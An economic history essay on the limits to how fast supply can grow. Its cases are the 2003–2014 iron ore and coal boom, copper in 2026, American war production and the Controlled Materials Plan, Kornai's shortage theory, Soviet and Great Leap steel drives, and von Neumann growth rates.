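Mining companies entered the boom after two bad decades. According to *The Mining Industry* (2011), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, real prices of coal and base metals in the late 1990s were at their lowest in at least a century. Japan had stagnated, and steel production in the former Soviet Union had fallen by more than a third. Mining companies merged to save money, and explored and invested little. Prospects for new iron ore mines were still poor in 2002, when the countries that made 80% of the world's steel, excluding China, agreed to cut capacity equal to 14% of world output.

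Demand picked up sharply in 2003, but forecasters kept underestimating Chinese growth until 2007, and mining companies took some time to believe the boom would last. Mining investment did not rise above its average share of GDP until the second half of the decade.

The prices and tonnages in the table are approximate. Ore prices up to 2008 are yearly contract prices without shipping. From 2009 they are spot prices delivered to China, so the two sets of prices are not strictly comparable. Coal prices are for Australian coking coal, which steelmakers bake into coke for their blast furnaces.

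| Year | Iron ore ($ per tonne) | Coking coal ($ per tonne) | Chinese ore imports (Mt) | Australian ore exports (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 20 | 46 | 148 | 190 |
| 2004 | 23 | 57 | 208 | 210 |
| 2005 | 40 | 125 | 275 | 240 |
| 2006 | 48 | 115 | 326 | 250 |
| 2007 | 53 | 98 | 383 | 270 |
| 2008 | 87 | 300 | 444 | 310 |
| 2009 | 80 | 129 | 628 | 360 |
| 2010 | 146 | 190 | 619 | 400 |
| 2011 | 168 | 290 | 686 | 440 |
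| 2012 | 128 | 210 | 744 | 490 |
| 2013 | 135 | 160 | 820 | 580 |
| 2014 | 97 | 125 | 933 | 720 |

Chinese iron ore imports tripled between 2003 and 2008, growing almost 25% a year. Much of the extra ore came from existing mines. Australian and Brazilian companies added trucks and trains, and Indian miners, many of them small, raised their shipments to China from about 30 Mt to 90 Mt. This was not enough to hold down the contract price, which more than quadrupled in those five years.

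The large additions came later. Australian exports grew by about 10% a year from 2003 to 2008 and by about 15% a year from 2008 to 2014, when Australian companies added around 410 Mt, more than twice the country's 2003 exports. Apart from the slump of 2009, the ore price stayed above $100 until 2014, nine years after its first big jump. Brazil was slower still. Its largest new mine, Vale's S11D in the Amazon, received its construction licence in 2013 and shipped its first ore in January 2017, after the price had halved from its 2011 level.

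Transport and weather limited the supply of coking coal as much as the mines did. Dozens of ships queued off Australian coal ports in 2007 because the railways and terminals could not move all the coal the mines produced. Floods in Queensland, the main exporting region, then cut supply in early 2008 and again in December 2010 and January 2011, and prices peaked after both floods. Bad weather therefore contributed to the 300% rise in Australia's resource export prices from 2003 to 2011, along with slow construction.

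The early shortage was due to too little investment. If companies had known in 2000 how much ore China would buy, they could have opened mines by about 2005, since Fortescue needed only five years starting from nothing. From around 2006 the limit was partly physical, because many companies were building at once. They ran short of giant haul-truck tyres, and wages for skilled workers in Western Australia rose sharply. Even so, the Australian industry grew faster after 2008, so the supply of equipment and labour evidently expanded.

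The ore price was high, even though not every tonne was scarce, because it had to keep high-cost Chinese mines open as long as Australia and Brazil could not replace them. China's ore is low-grade and costly to process, and *Drivers of metal prices since 1900* notes that for coastal steelmakers it could cost more than imports. Australian companies had much lower costs and earned enormous profits, which gave them both the reason and the money to expand.

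### Copper against lithium and nickel

In the same boom, the average copper price rose from about $1,780 a tonne in 2003 to about $8,800 in 2011, but mine output rose only from 13.6 Mt to 16.1 Mt, or 2.1% a year. Few large deposits were ready to develop, and the ore at old mines got poorer each year, so some of the new capacity only replaced their lost output.

Lithium miners responded within about two years when prices rose after 2015. Australian output grew from about 14,000 tonnes in 2016 to almost 59,000 in 2018, and world output in 2025 was nine times its 2015 level. Pilbara Minerals, one of the new Australian producers, started drilling its Pilgangoora deposit in 2014 and shipped its first concentrate in 2018. The deposit lay near the surface, within trucking distance of an existing port, in a district that tantalum miners had already explored.

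Government policy drove the growth of Indonesian nickel output. In January 2014 Indonesia banned exports of raw ore to make companies smelt it at home, and mine output fell from more than 800,000 tonnes of nickel in 2013 to under 200,000. Chinese companies, led by the stainless steel maker Tsingshan, then built smelters next to the ore, with their own coal-fired power stations. Output regained its 2013 level in 2019 and reached 2.31 million tonnes in 2024, nearly three times the 2013 level.

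The amount of rock that miners had to move explains little of the difference. If copper ore contains about 0.6% metal, raising world copper output by 1.6% takes a little over 60 Mt of extra ore a year, and Australian iron ore miners added about 70 Mt a year between 2008 and 2014. Copper ore needs more processing, since a concentrator must grind it to powder, while most Pilbara iron ore needs only crushing and screening. This makes a copper mine more expensive but does not explain decades of delay.

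Access to known, shallow deposits probably mattered more. The lithium and nickel companies could skip most of the search, and they worked in places where the authorities wanted the mines. Their industries were also small enough to draw builders and equipment from much larger industries. Indonesia's rapid expansion involved clearing forest and burning a great deal of coal, which other governments might not have accepted. Chinese buyers also financed many of the projects, so miners did not have to persuade a bank that the boom would last.

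### Copper in 2026

Copper smelting capacity is still outgrowing mine supply. A smelter normally charges a mining company a fee, the treatment charge, for turning its concentrate into metal. S&P Global's *Concentrate supply remains tightest segment of copper value chain* (2026) reports that the yearly benchmark fell from $21 a tonne in 2025 to zero in 2026. The spot charge had reached minus $125 by late June, so smelters were in effect paying miners for concentrate to process. Some could afford this because they also sell sulphuric acid and precious metals or receive government support.

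China is the main reason mines responded more slowly than smelters. *Acid test*, an article on the 2026 minerals outlook of the International Energy Agency (IEA), attributes more than 90% of the growth in smelter output since 2005 to Chinese plants. Smelters outside China now run at less than 70% of capacity. China's largest smelters have agreed to cut capacity by more than 10% this year, and Beijing has halted about 2 Mt of planned smelting capacity, but the IEA considers that too little to balance the market. Mines are the bottleneck, since smelters are competing for concentrate and standing idle for lack of it.

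Copper mine output was growing slowly even before the disruptions of 2026. The Russian producer Nornickel expects it to rise 1.6% in 2026, to 23.6 Mt, with new projects supplying only 0.3 Mt. Accidents and other disruptions reduced output by 1.5 Mt in 2025. After a mudflow in September, Indonesia's Grasberg mine ended the year with only about half its 2024 output, and it may not recover fully until 2028. Flooding also cut production at Kamoa-Kakula in the DRC. In February 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off about half of the world's seaborne trade in sulphur, which is used to make the acid that miners need to dissolve copper out of some ores. China then banned exports of sulphuric acid from May.

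Prices have nonetheless swung for reasons largely unrelated to mining. London copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data, tariff clarity* (2026). In November the New York price fell 15.4%, its worst month since 2011, according to Dow Jones' *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026). MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026) attributes the fall to a sell-off in technology shares and worries about American tariffs. On 4 December, London copper traded at about $12,051, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026). That is still nearly seven times its average price in 2003, without adjusting for inflation.

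Stockpiling makes it harder to tell how scarce copper is. Traders shipped large amounts of refined copper to the United States in case of tariffs, and some now want to ship it out again. Nornickel expects a refined surplus of 250,000 tonnes this year, about three days of consumption, but thinks the market would look tight without the hoarding. Canadian Mining Journal's *Global copper surplus to more than triple by 2027* (2026) reports that the International Copper Study Group expects a much larger surplus next year as new smelters open. Refined copper can be in surplus while concentrate is scarce because smelters also melt scrap, but they cannot make up for slow mines indefinitely.

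AI data centres are expected to account for only a few percent of copper demand. The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035* cites an IEA estimate that they could use 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes a year by 2030, or up to 2% of demand. Total copper consumption rose by about 1 million tonnes in 2025 alone. *Metalli e intelligenza artificiale. Siamo sicuri che il boom non sia un'illusione?* (Gozzetti, 2026) cites a World Economic Forum estimate that data centres will account for less than 0.9% of demand in 2035. That figure leaves out the power lines and transformers that connect them. Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy, estimates that including these would make data centres' demand three or four times as high, raising the share to about 3%.

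The highest estimate comes from Ivan Bebek, head of the copper exploration company Coppernico Metals, who has an interest in a high number. He told MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026) that data centres and their power infrastructure could account for 16–18% of copper demand in about ten years, though some of that infrastructure would presumably serve other users too. Still, even half a million tonnes is more than mines are adding this year, so data centres can push up the price while supply grows this slowly. Data centres have also affected the price through investors, who bought copper as a bet on AI and sold it along with chip shares in November.

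Few people in the industry expect copper supply to grow quickly. Shahid (2026), in *Resourcing Tomorrow*, reports that no major new copper production is likely before 2030. Chile's copper commission raised its price forecast for 2027 by 17% while cutting its forecasts of Chilean output, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Chile copper outlook worsens as price forecast rises* (2026). The IEA projects that mines will supply about 25% less copper than the world needs in 2035, down from a 30% shortfall in its previous outlook. Higher prices would close such a gap, so the projection is mainly useful as a measure of how many more projects are needed.

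### How long a mining limit lasts

How long a supply limit lasts depends on what miners have ready when prices rise. Owners of a working mine can often add shifts and trucks within a year, and expanding production from a known deposit usually takes two to four years. Opening a new mine takes about five years if geologists have already found the ore and the authorities want the project, as in the Pilbara. It can take ten to thirty years if people oppose the mine or nobody has found the deposit yet.

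When a boom surprises everyone, investors take time to believe in it, which adds to the time needed to build mines. That is why iron ore stayed expensive for most of a decade, even though the physical work took two or three years. Copper supply has been limited for longer, and part of that limit is permanent in that each new mine costs more. The cost per tonne of expanding an existing copper mine has risen 65% since 2020 and now matches what opening a new one used to cost.

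Mines did not respond slowly because of a shortage of ore in the ground. USGS put world copper reserves at about 470 Mt in 2003. Miners have since extracted more than 400 Mt, yet reserves now stand at roughly 1,000 Mt, because companies kept exploring and higher prices made poorer ore worth mining. New finds have become rarer, however. The Deep Dive counts 14 copper deposits found in the past decade, compared with 225 in the 23 years before. That count probably understates recent finds, since companies need years of drilling to learn how large a deposit is, but it is a reason to expect that finding new deposits will take longer in future.

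Once the new Australian iron ore mines were running, the price fell by two-thirds, from $168 a tonne in 2011 to about $56 in 2015, even though Chinese imports kept rising.

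## What happened when governments wanted as much as industry could make?

Steelmakers in 1947 and iron ore miners in 2002 had to guess how much their customers would buy, and many guessed low. A government at war removes most of that guesswork. It buys nearly everything industry can produce, pays for new factories and bears the loss if they stand idle afterwards. A central planner can do the same in peacetime by setting steel targets far above what the mills can make and paying for new mills whether or not they will earn a profit.

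Wars and planned economies are the best tests of supply capacity. When buyers will take any amount and investors cannot lose money, only shortages of plants, materials, power or workers, or bad management of them, can hold output back. Even so, a government at war wants tanks this year more than steel mills in three years, so it may refuse to build capacity while it badly needs steel. Officials can also order so much at once that the confusion lowers output.

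### American materials, 1939–45

The table shows American output in thousands of tonnes. The steel and rubber figures from 1941 on come from *War Production in 1944* (1945), a report by the War Production Board, which directed industry from January 1942. Most of the aluminium and magnesium figures come from USGS. The 1939 rubber figure is approximate. The last column gives actual capacity in January 1945 for steel, and the yearly capacity the government was aiming for in 1942 for the other materials.

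| Material | 1939 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 47,900 | 75,200 | 78,000 | 81,000 | 81,300 | 86,600 |
| Aluminium | 149 | 280 | 473 | 835 | about 700 | about 910 |
| Magnesium | 3 | 15 | 44 | 167 | about 150 | about 330 |
| Synthetic rubber | about 2 | 9 | 23 | 235 | 765 | about 810 |

American steel output rose by 70% from 1939 to 1944, but mills had used only about 65% of their capacity in 1939. Capacity rose from 74.2 Mt in January 1939 to 86.6 Mt in January 1945, according to *Steel Ingot Capacity for United States*, a series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. If the mills of 1939 had run at the 95% rate of 1944, they would have made about 70 Mt. Idle plant therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in output and new plant for the rest. Mills used the idle plant first. Output grew by 25% a year from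 1939 to 1941 and by 2.6% a year from then until 1944.

The light metals had no such reserve. *Aluminum*, a short history of the wartime industry, puts American smelting capacity in 1938 at 300 million pounds (about 136,000 tonnes), all of it owned by Alcoa. Output in 1939 was already higher than that, so nearly all the later growth came from new smelters. New plants also accounted for nearly all the growth in magnesium and synthetic rubber, which were tiny industries before the war.

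### Two years of hesitation, then fast building

Demand did not become unlimited as soon as war broke out in Europe. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff 1996) reports that in 1939 a board of businessmen advised President Roosevelt that the United States needed no new steel or aluminium capacity. Alcoa set aside $150 million of its own money to double its plant, but it was behind on deliveries at the end of 1940, according to Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*. Time's *More Aluminum* says that everyone involved had badly underestimated how much metal the country would need. The government then put up $250 million for plants that it would own and private companies would run.

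Steel capacity took longer to expand. William Hauck, the government's expert on steel expansion, told an industry meeting in November 1941 that a superior had said on 28 May that no expansion seemed necessary. The next day the same man was discussing 10 to 15 million tons of it, because the President had asked for a study. Even after officials approved new pig iron capacity, Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's loans, signed contracts for barely half of it in two and a half months. Time's *Paper Plans* attributes the delay to his fear of a glut after the war. Until late 1941, then, American steel capacity was mainly investment-limited, and the government was now one of the hesitant investors.

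Once officials had decided, building went quickly:

- **Magnesium.** Plants using a new process, which reduced the ore with ferrosilicon and needed less electricity, took six months to a year, according to Time's *More Magnesium*.
- **Aluminium.** Alcoa signed a power contract for a smelter at Vancouver, Washington, in December 1939 and made its first metal there the next September. *Timeline II The War Years* reports that the plant became the model for eight other wartime smelters.
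- **Steel.** Hauck expected the first output from his programme in six to nine months, a substantial part of it within 18 months and all of it in about two years, according to the transcript in the Office for Emergency Management's *The Situation in Steel* (1941).
- **Synthetic rubber.** Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 cut off more than 90% of American crude rubber imports. Synthetic output reached the planned rate of about 800,000 tonnes a year in the spring of 1944, roughly two and a half years later.

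Some of these times are shorter than the peacetime ones, but not dramatically. GAO's minimum for new American capacity in the 1970s was 21 months, and the Chinese steelworks at Caofeidian took 26. The wartime achievement was mostly starting so many projects at once. American spending on new industrial plant and other facilities rose from $16.7 billion in 1941 to $21.8 billion in 1942, and the federal government paid for almost two-thirds of the 1942 total.

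The supply of electricity limited where light-metal plants could be built. The War Production Board authorised an aluminium smelter in Brooklyn, where power was among the most expensive in the country, because the city had spare generating capacity. Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia got smelters for the same reason. For magnesium, planners set too high a target. Wilson (1943), in *Magnesium*, reports that the Board set a goal of 362,500 short tons a year in February 1942, then reduced it after engineers developed incendiary bombs that used other materials.

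### Why steel grew so much less

Steel's large base explains part of the difference. American steelmakers raised yearly output by about 33 Mt between 1939 and 1944, about twenty times the combined increase in aluminium, magnesium and rubber. New steel plant provided about 11 Mt of that, still about seven times the other three industries' combined increase. Steelmakers could not get builders and equipment from the rest of the economy as easily as these small industries could.

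Building steelworks also uses steel. The government's 1941 plan to add 10 million short tons of capacity (9.1 Mt) would have cost $1.25 billion and used over 1.1 million short tons of steel in each of two years. By 1942 the estimate had risen to more than 4 million tons of steel for an expansion of 9.7 million short tons, according to Time's *What Price Scrap?*. These figures imply 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes of steel for each tonne of yearly capacity, so a finished mill would replace the steel used to build it within about five months.

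That is a very good return, but a slow one, so the steel shortages of 1942 were a reason to build fewer steel mills. A mill begun in the spring of 1942 would have produced little steel before late 1943, and in the meantime the shipyards would have gone without the steel used to build it. The 4 million tons would have built roughly a thousand Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ship of the war, at a time when German submarines were sinking ships faster than the Allies could replace them.

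Other construction had already taken much of the steel supply. Time's *Production Tripped Up* reports that the 1942 building programme used 11 million tons of steel, half of it for army camps and bases. This construction took 12% of the country's steel plate capacity and 36% of its structural shapes, the beams and columns that also go into new mills. Scrap was short too, and five furnaces in Pennsylvania and Ohio shut down for lack of it in the autumn of 1941. Hauck's programme therefore included blast furnaces and equipment to make a scrap substitute from pig iron, as well as steel furnaces.

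Planners wanted about 89 Mt of capacity by mid-1943, but the industry didn't reach that level until 1949, four years after the war.

FRED's series also shows that American steel capacity grew far more slowly during the Second World War than was physically possible. It grew by only 3.2% a year between January 1940 and January 1945, because the government preferred other uses for the steel. Capacity had grown by 8.7% a year between 1915 and 1918, when foreign armies were buying and the industry was about half as large, and it grew by 6.1% a year between 1951 and 1954.

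Copper came closer to a true supply limit. Refined output rose from 1.18 Mt in 1941 to 1.27 Mt in 1942, did not grow in 1943 and fell in 1944. The War Production Board blamed declining employment and the growing amount of waste rock that miners had to strip away. It kept total supply up in 1944 by importing 12% more refined copper. Scrap, including spent cartridge cases from the battlefields, provided about 45% of the total.

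There was so little extra steel and copper that weapons production had to grow by taking materials from other users. At fixed prices, munitions output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $56.4 billion in 1943, while steel output rose 8%. Carmakers built their last civilian car in February 1942. By 1944 the armed forces and the merchant shipbuilding programme took 55% of the country's carbon steel and 78% of its aluminium.

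### The feasibility dispute of 1942

The army, the navy and the agencies supplying America's allies each placed their own orders, and nobody checked the total. When the War Production Board added up the programmes in January 1942, it got about $60 billion for the year. It estimated that the economy could produce about $40 billion, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history of wartime administration.

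The case for cutting the programmes came from Robert Nathan, an economist who chaired the Board's Planning Committee, and Simon Kuznets, who led the committee's research section and had developed the American national accounts. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that a memo Kuznets wrote in March 1942 may have been the first to identify the problem. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes the economists' case as an analysis of national product and the labour force. In outline, they estimated how many more people could work and how much those people would add to national output, then subtracted what civilians needed from the total to find the largest possible war programme.

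In October 1942 Nathan told the Board that its programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion. American national product in 1943 turned out to be $188 billion, so the full programme would have left about $73 billion for everything else, compared with $102 billion the year before. Actual war output in 1943 was $83 billion. The programme totals and the national accounts don't cover exactly the same items, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

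The other side included General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply services, Undersecretary of War Robert Patterson and the navy's head of procurement, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute. Somervell advised hiding the economists' report from thoughtful men, and the book takes its title from that advice. Supporters of high targets thought the targets would spur everyone on, and it was hard to prove in advance that industry could not meet them.

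Nathan and Kuznets replied that an impossible target lowers output, because contractors who start more than they can finish tie up steel and workers in things nobody can use. Their report found that producers were well ahead of schedule on easy items and far behind on the harder items needed with them. In certain shipyards, inspectors found steel that the builders could not use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed ships to hunt submarines. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) cites the historian Alan Milward's finding that the government helped build whole factories that had no chance of getting raw materials.

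The economists largely won. The President backed a request that the military chiefs revise their plans, and the army's programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by November. The economists had been too cautious, since industry made about 10% more in 1942 than they had thought possible, and the armed forces grew beyond the 10.8 million that the Board's chairman, Donald Nelson, had doubted he could supply. Still, an error of about 10% in an economy changing that fast suggests that American output in 1942 was close to what the available workers and plants could produce.

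### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

After cutting the total, the government still had to decide who should get the steel. It had been handing out priority ratings, which obliged suppliers to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. Officials and contractors gave A-1 ratings to nearly everything, so in late 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, and it later added higher ratings. Ratings determined which orders mills filled first, but they did not ensure that there was enough steel for every rated order.

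In November 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced a replacement called the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that almost every weapon needs at least one of them and that demand for everything else would follow. The plan worked in five steps.

1. Each of seven claimants, such as the War Department, the navy and the office that supplied America's allies, estimated how much of each metal it needed.
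2. The Board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each claimant an allotment.
3. Each claimant cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed allotment numbers, which worked like ration tickets, to their subcontractors and finally to the mills.
5. The mills filled only orders that carried a number and reported their shipments to the Board.

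Companies that made common parts for many customers got their allotments directly from the Board. A company that cheated risked a $10,000 fine, and its managers risked a year in prison.

The table gives the amounts for the last quarter of 1943, in thousands of tonnes. The aluminium supply includes more than new metal from American smelters.

| Material | Claimants' requests | Expected supply | Allotted to claimants | Passed on to main contractors |
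|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel | 17,780 | 13,950 | 15,150 | 14,420 |
| Copper | 204 | 156 | 165 | 150 |
| Aluminium | 364 | 355 | 330 | 311 |

The claimants asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills could make, partly because they expected cuts. Yet they did not use everything they received. They passed on less aluminium and copper than the country was producing, and Landon-Lane and Rockoff report that further allotments probably went unused at each later stage. This suggests that the metals were not badly scarce.

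### Did the plan matter?

Until recently, most historians treated the plan as the turning point of American war production. The journalist Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 book did most to establish this view, pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled from 1942, before the plan took effect, to 1943.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at monthly figures instead. The plan became compulsory in July 1943, when munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. Copper output peaked in June 1943, aluminium in October and steel in March 1944, and output then fell because the armed forces cut their orders. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also tested for changes in the trend of munitions output. They found a jump in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and a slowdown in late 1943 or early 1944, but no general acceleration when the plan began. In shipyards, output per hour rose by about 12% between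 July 1943 and its peak a few months later, but most of that gain probably came from building the same ship repeatedly.

They propose that the economy behaved more like a gold rush. The government offered high prices at little risk, companies and workers rushed in, and the weapons arrived once factories had been built and people trained. The plan was also less centralised than the system before it, which had tried to ration many more materials plant by plant.

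The timing rules out a large effect of the plan on output growth, but a modest effect on waste is harder to exclude. Estimates of the plan's effect were positive for every type of munitions except aircraft, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The War Production Board noted that orders for iron castings, which the plan did not cover, piled up in 1944 just as orders for rolled steel had before the plan. The Board had an interest in showing that the plan worked, but comparing covered and uncovered metals is reasonable. Either way, the 1943 surge came mainly from factories that the government and its contractors had begun building in 1941 and 1942.

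### Kornai's two kinds of economy

The Hungarian economist János Kornai, who worked for decades in a planned economy, gave a general explanation for shortages like those of 1942 in a 1979 article and in his book *Economics of Shortage* (1980). In his account, a private firm must normally cover its costs from sales, which he called a hard budget constraint, so it buys inputs only for goods it expects to sell. It usually stops raising output while it still has spare machines and could get more materials. An economy of such firms is **demand-constrained**.

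A state firm under central planning has a soft budget constraint, because the state will cover its losses. Its manager gains from a bigger plant and loses little if the plant never makes a profit, so the firm asks for as much steel, labour and equipment as it can get. Every firm does the same and expands until it runs out of an input. An economy of such firms is **resource-constrained**.

An economy can run short of one input while others go unused. Suppose a factory has enough steel for 100 tractors, enough workers for 90 and enough engines for 60. It makes 60 tractors and leaves much of its steel and labour idle. Next time its manager will hoard engines, which makes the shortage worse for other factories. Kornai therefore expected shortage and slack to exist together. Here, a resource-constrained economy counts as supply-limited, but its output can be well below what the same resources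 could produce with better coordination.

Inventories help to distinguish demand-constrained economies from resource-constrained ones. Firms in a demand-constrained economy hold large stocks of finished goods and few inputs, because materials are easy to buy and customers are hard to find. In a resource-constrained economy the proportions are reversed.

By this test the United States was resource-constrained for about a year and a half from early 1942, when shipyards hoarded steel and every contract carried a top priority. By early 1944 it had idle smelters and surplus metal again. The Chinese steel industry of the 2010s is a mixed case, because its mills had soft budgets but made more steel than builders and factories wanted.

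### Soviet steel, 1928–40

The Soviet Union is the longest test of forced demand. Its mills produced about 4.3 Mt of steel in 1928, when the first Five-Year Plan began, roughly what the same territory had made in 1913. The plan called for 10.4 Mt within five years, and Stalin later raised several targets. Output in 1932 was 5.9 Mt.

The plants that the plan had paid for then began to open, and output tripled in five years to 17.7 Mt in 1937. It grew by 24.5% a year, compared with 8.7% a year between 1928 and 1932. The delay was largely due to the time it took to build steelworks. Workers started building Magnitogorsk, a giant steelworks in the southern Urals, in 1929, but its first blast furnace didn't make iron until early 1932, and the plant didn't make steel until 1933.

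Much of the equipment was also foreign. The Depression had left Western machine makers short of customers, so they had spare capacity to fill Soviet orders. Soviet growth in those years therefore depended partly on idle capacity abroad, which would not exist if the whole world economy were expanding at once.

Output then stalled, reaching only 18.3 Mt in 1940. Historians' explanations include the arrest of managers and engineers in 1937 and 1938, fuel shortages, and the diversion of money and skilled workers to armaments. Over the whole twelve years, output grew by an average of 12.9% a year.

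The tonnage overstates what users got. Planners rewarded mills for weight, so managers preferred heavy rails and plates to the thin sheet and alloy steel that machine builders needed. They also passed much defective metal as good. Builders started more projects than they could supply and left many of them unfinished for years, much as Kornai's theory predicts.

The state paid for imported machinery partly by exporting grain that it took from peasants it had forced onto collective farms. It exported about 5 Mt in 1931. Famine followed in 1932 and 1933, above all in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain regions of southern Russia. Historians put the deaths at roughly 5 to 9 million. Steel targets were only one cause, along with collectivisation and the state's use of food to break resistance, but the drive for heavy industry was the main reason the state wanted so much grain. The state also used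 prisoners and deported peasants to build Magnitogorsk and other sites.

### The Great Leap Forward, 1958–61

China raised steel output from 1.35 Mt in 1952 to 5.35 Mt in 1957, or almost 32% a year, by using Soviet designs and equipment and rebuilding works damaged in war. In August 1958 Mao Zedong's government decided that output should double within that year, although the country had made only about 4 Mt in the first eight months.

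No steelworks can open in four months, so officials relied on labour, which was abundant. By the end of the year about 90 million people were digging ore, cutting wood and tending small furnaces, many in villages where nobody knew how to make steel. Families gave up pots and tools to be melted down. Workers stripped hillsides of trees to make charcoal when coal ran short.

Officials announced steel output of 11.1 Mt for 1958. They later conceded that about 3 Mt of it, from the small furnaces, was useless because it contained too much sulphur and other impurities for mills to roll. Usable output was therefore about 8 Mt, still 50% more than in 1957, and most of it came from the modern works.

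| Year | Steel output (Mt) |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 5.35 |
| 1958 | 11.1, of which about 8 usable |
| 1959 | 13.9 |
| 1960 | 18.7 |
| 1961 | 8.7 |
| 1962 | 6.7 |

After 1958 the growth in China's steel output came from larger plants, which managers ran flat out and without proper maintenance. Investment rose from about a quarter of national income in 1957 to 44% in 1959. In 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its engineers, and in 1961 steel output fell by more than half as coal and food ran short and the government abandoned the Great Leap Forward. The government sent about 20 million workers back to the countryside. Steel output grew by 52% a year from 1957 to 1960, but by only 4.5% a year from 1957 to 1962.

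The furnaces took workers from the fields during the autumn harvest of 1958. Grain output fell from 200 Mt in 1958 to about 144 Mt in 1960. Local officials reported invented harvest figures, and the state took its share based on those figures and kept exporting grain. Historians estimate that between 15 and 45 million people died in the famine. The economists Wei Li and Dennis Yang attributed about a third of the fall in grain output to the diversion of farm workers and other resources to industry, and more than a quarter to excessive grain collection, which left farmers too hungry to work hard.

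### How fast forced demand went, and what ran out

| Case | Years | Growth a year | Doubling time (years) | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel output | 1939–41 | 25% | 3.1 | Idle furnaces, then scrap |
| US steel capacity | 1940–45 | 3.2% | 22 | Structural steel and plate |
| US aluminium output | 1939–43 | 54% | 1.6 | Smelters and electricity |
| US magnesium output | 1939–43 | 172% | 0.7 | Plants and electricity |
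| US synthetic rubber output | 1942–44 | 479% | 0.4 | Plants and the parts for them |
| Soviet steel output | 1928–40 | 12.9% | 5.7 | Food, skilled workers, foreign currency |
| Soviet steel output | 1932–37 | 24.5% | 3.2 | As above |
| Chinese steel output | 1957–60 | 52% | 1.7 | Coal, good ore, farm labour |
| Chinese steel output | 1957–62 | 4.5% | 16 | Food |

In the United States, the scarcest resources changed during the war. Steel and copper were scarce in 1942, and components such as valves and electric motors in 1943. By 1944 the War Production Board had more aluminium and magnesium than it needed. It had closed about half of the country's aluminium smelting capacity and left several completed steel facilities unopened. By then only labour was really tight. Unemployment had fallen from 5 million in 1941 to 840,000, while the armed forces had grown from 1.6 million to 11.4 million.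 Lumber, textiles and leather, which planners had hardly worried about in 1942, became scarce because their workers had left for better-paid jobs in war factories.

The poorer countries ran out of food, because most of their people were farmers. Each worker who moved to a steelworks still needed grain, but fewer farmers were left to grow it, and they had little machinery to replace the lost labour. One rich country took millions of people out of civilian work and still raised total output by about 22% in real terms between 1941 and 1944.

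Forced demand did not sustain faster growth in steel output than ordinary booms did. Japanese output in the 1960s and Chinese output from 2000 to 2010 grew by 15.5% and 17.3% a year, both faster than Soviet output over twelve years. The fastest Soviet spell, 24.5% a year from a base of 6 Mt, was slightly slower than China's 26% a year from a base of 222 Mt between 2003 and 2005. Stalin's planners wasted so much that their record is a poor guide to the fastest possible pace, but even with demand for all the steel they could make, they had to wait three or four years for new mills.

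## How fast could industry reproduce itself with known methods?

Within about five months, an American steel mill of 1942 could produce as much steel as went into building it. But a mill also needs cranes, motors, ore and electricity, and the industries that supply these need steel and machines too. We have to account for all of these purchases together to find out how fast industry as a whole could expand.

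The **von Neumann growth rate** is the fastest steady rate at which an economy with given production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. We can compute it from the input-output tables that economists used in the postwar steel dispute, along with figures on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds per unit of yearly output and how fast they wear out. Leontief began compiling the tables in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to compute the rate in a paper published in English in 1945.

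### An economy of two industries

A simplified model economy makes only steel and machinery, and machines do all the work. Making a tonne of machinery takes a tonne of steel. Steelworks need 0.2 tonnes of machinery for each tonne of steel they make per year, and machinery factories need 0.8 tonnes for each tonne of machinery they make per year.

If the machine makers produce 100 tonnes a year, the steelworks must supply 100 tonnes of steel. This requires 20 tonnes of machinery at the steelworks and 80 at the machine makers. The economy holds 100 tonnes of machinery and makes another 100 tonnes each year, so its stock can grow at a rate of 1 per year. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, 10 of the new tonnes replace old ones and the rate falls to 0.9.

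These growth rates, and all those below, are continuous, because each new machine immediately starts helping to make more. At a rate of *g*, the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ *g* years, which is 0.69 years at a rate of 1 and 0.77 years at 0.9. A rate of 1 means growth of 172% over a year.

For a real economy the bookkeeping is the same, with hundreds of industries. For each good,

output = amount that industries use up + replacement of worn-out capital + *g* × capital stock

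or, for all goods at once, **x** = A**x** + D**x** + *g*B**x**. Here **x** lists every industry's output, and the tables A, D and B give the inputs, the yearly replacement and the capital that each industry needs per unit of output. Only one value of *g* allows every industry to have a positive output. The equation also gives the mix of industries that can grow at that rate, which in the example is a tonne of steel for every tonne of machinery. An economy that starts with a different mix needs time to shift.

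### What a delay costs

The example assumes that a machine starts work on the day it is finished, whereas a steelworks takes years to build. To see how much this matters, treat all capital as a single good, *K*. Each unit of capital produces *a* units of output a year, and all of the output goes into new plant that starts work *τ* years later. The growth of capital today therefore equals the output of *τ* years ago:

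d*K*/d*t* = *a* × *K*(*t* − *τ*)

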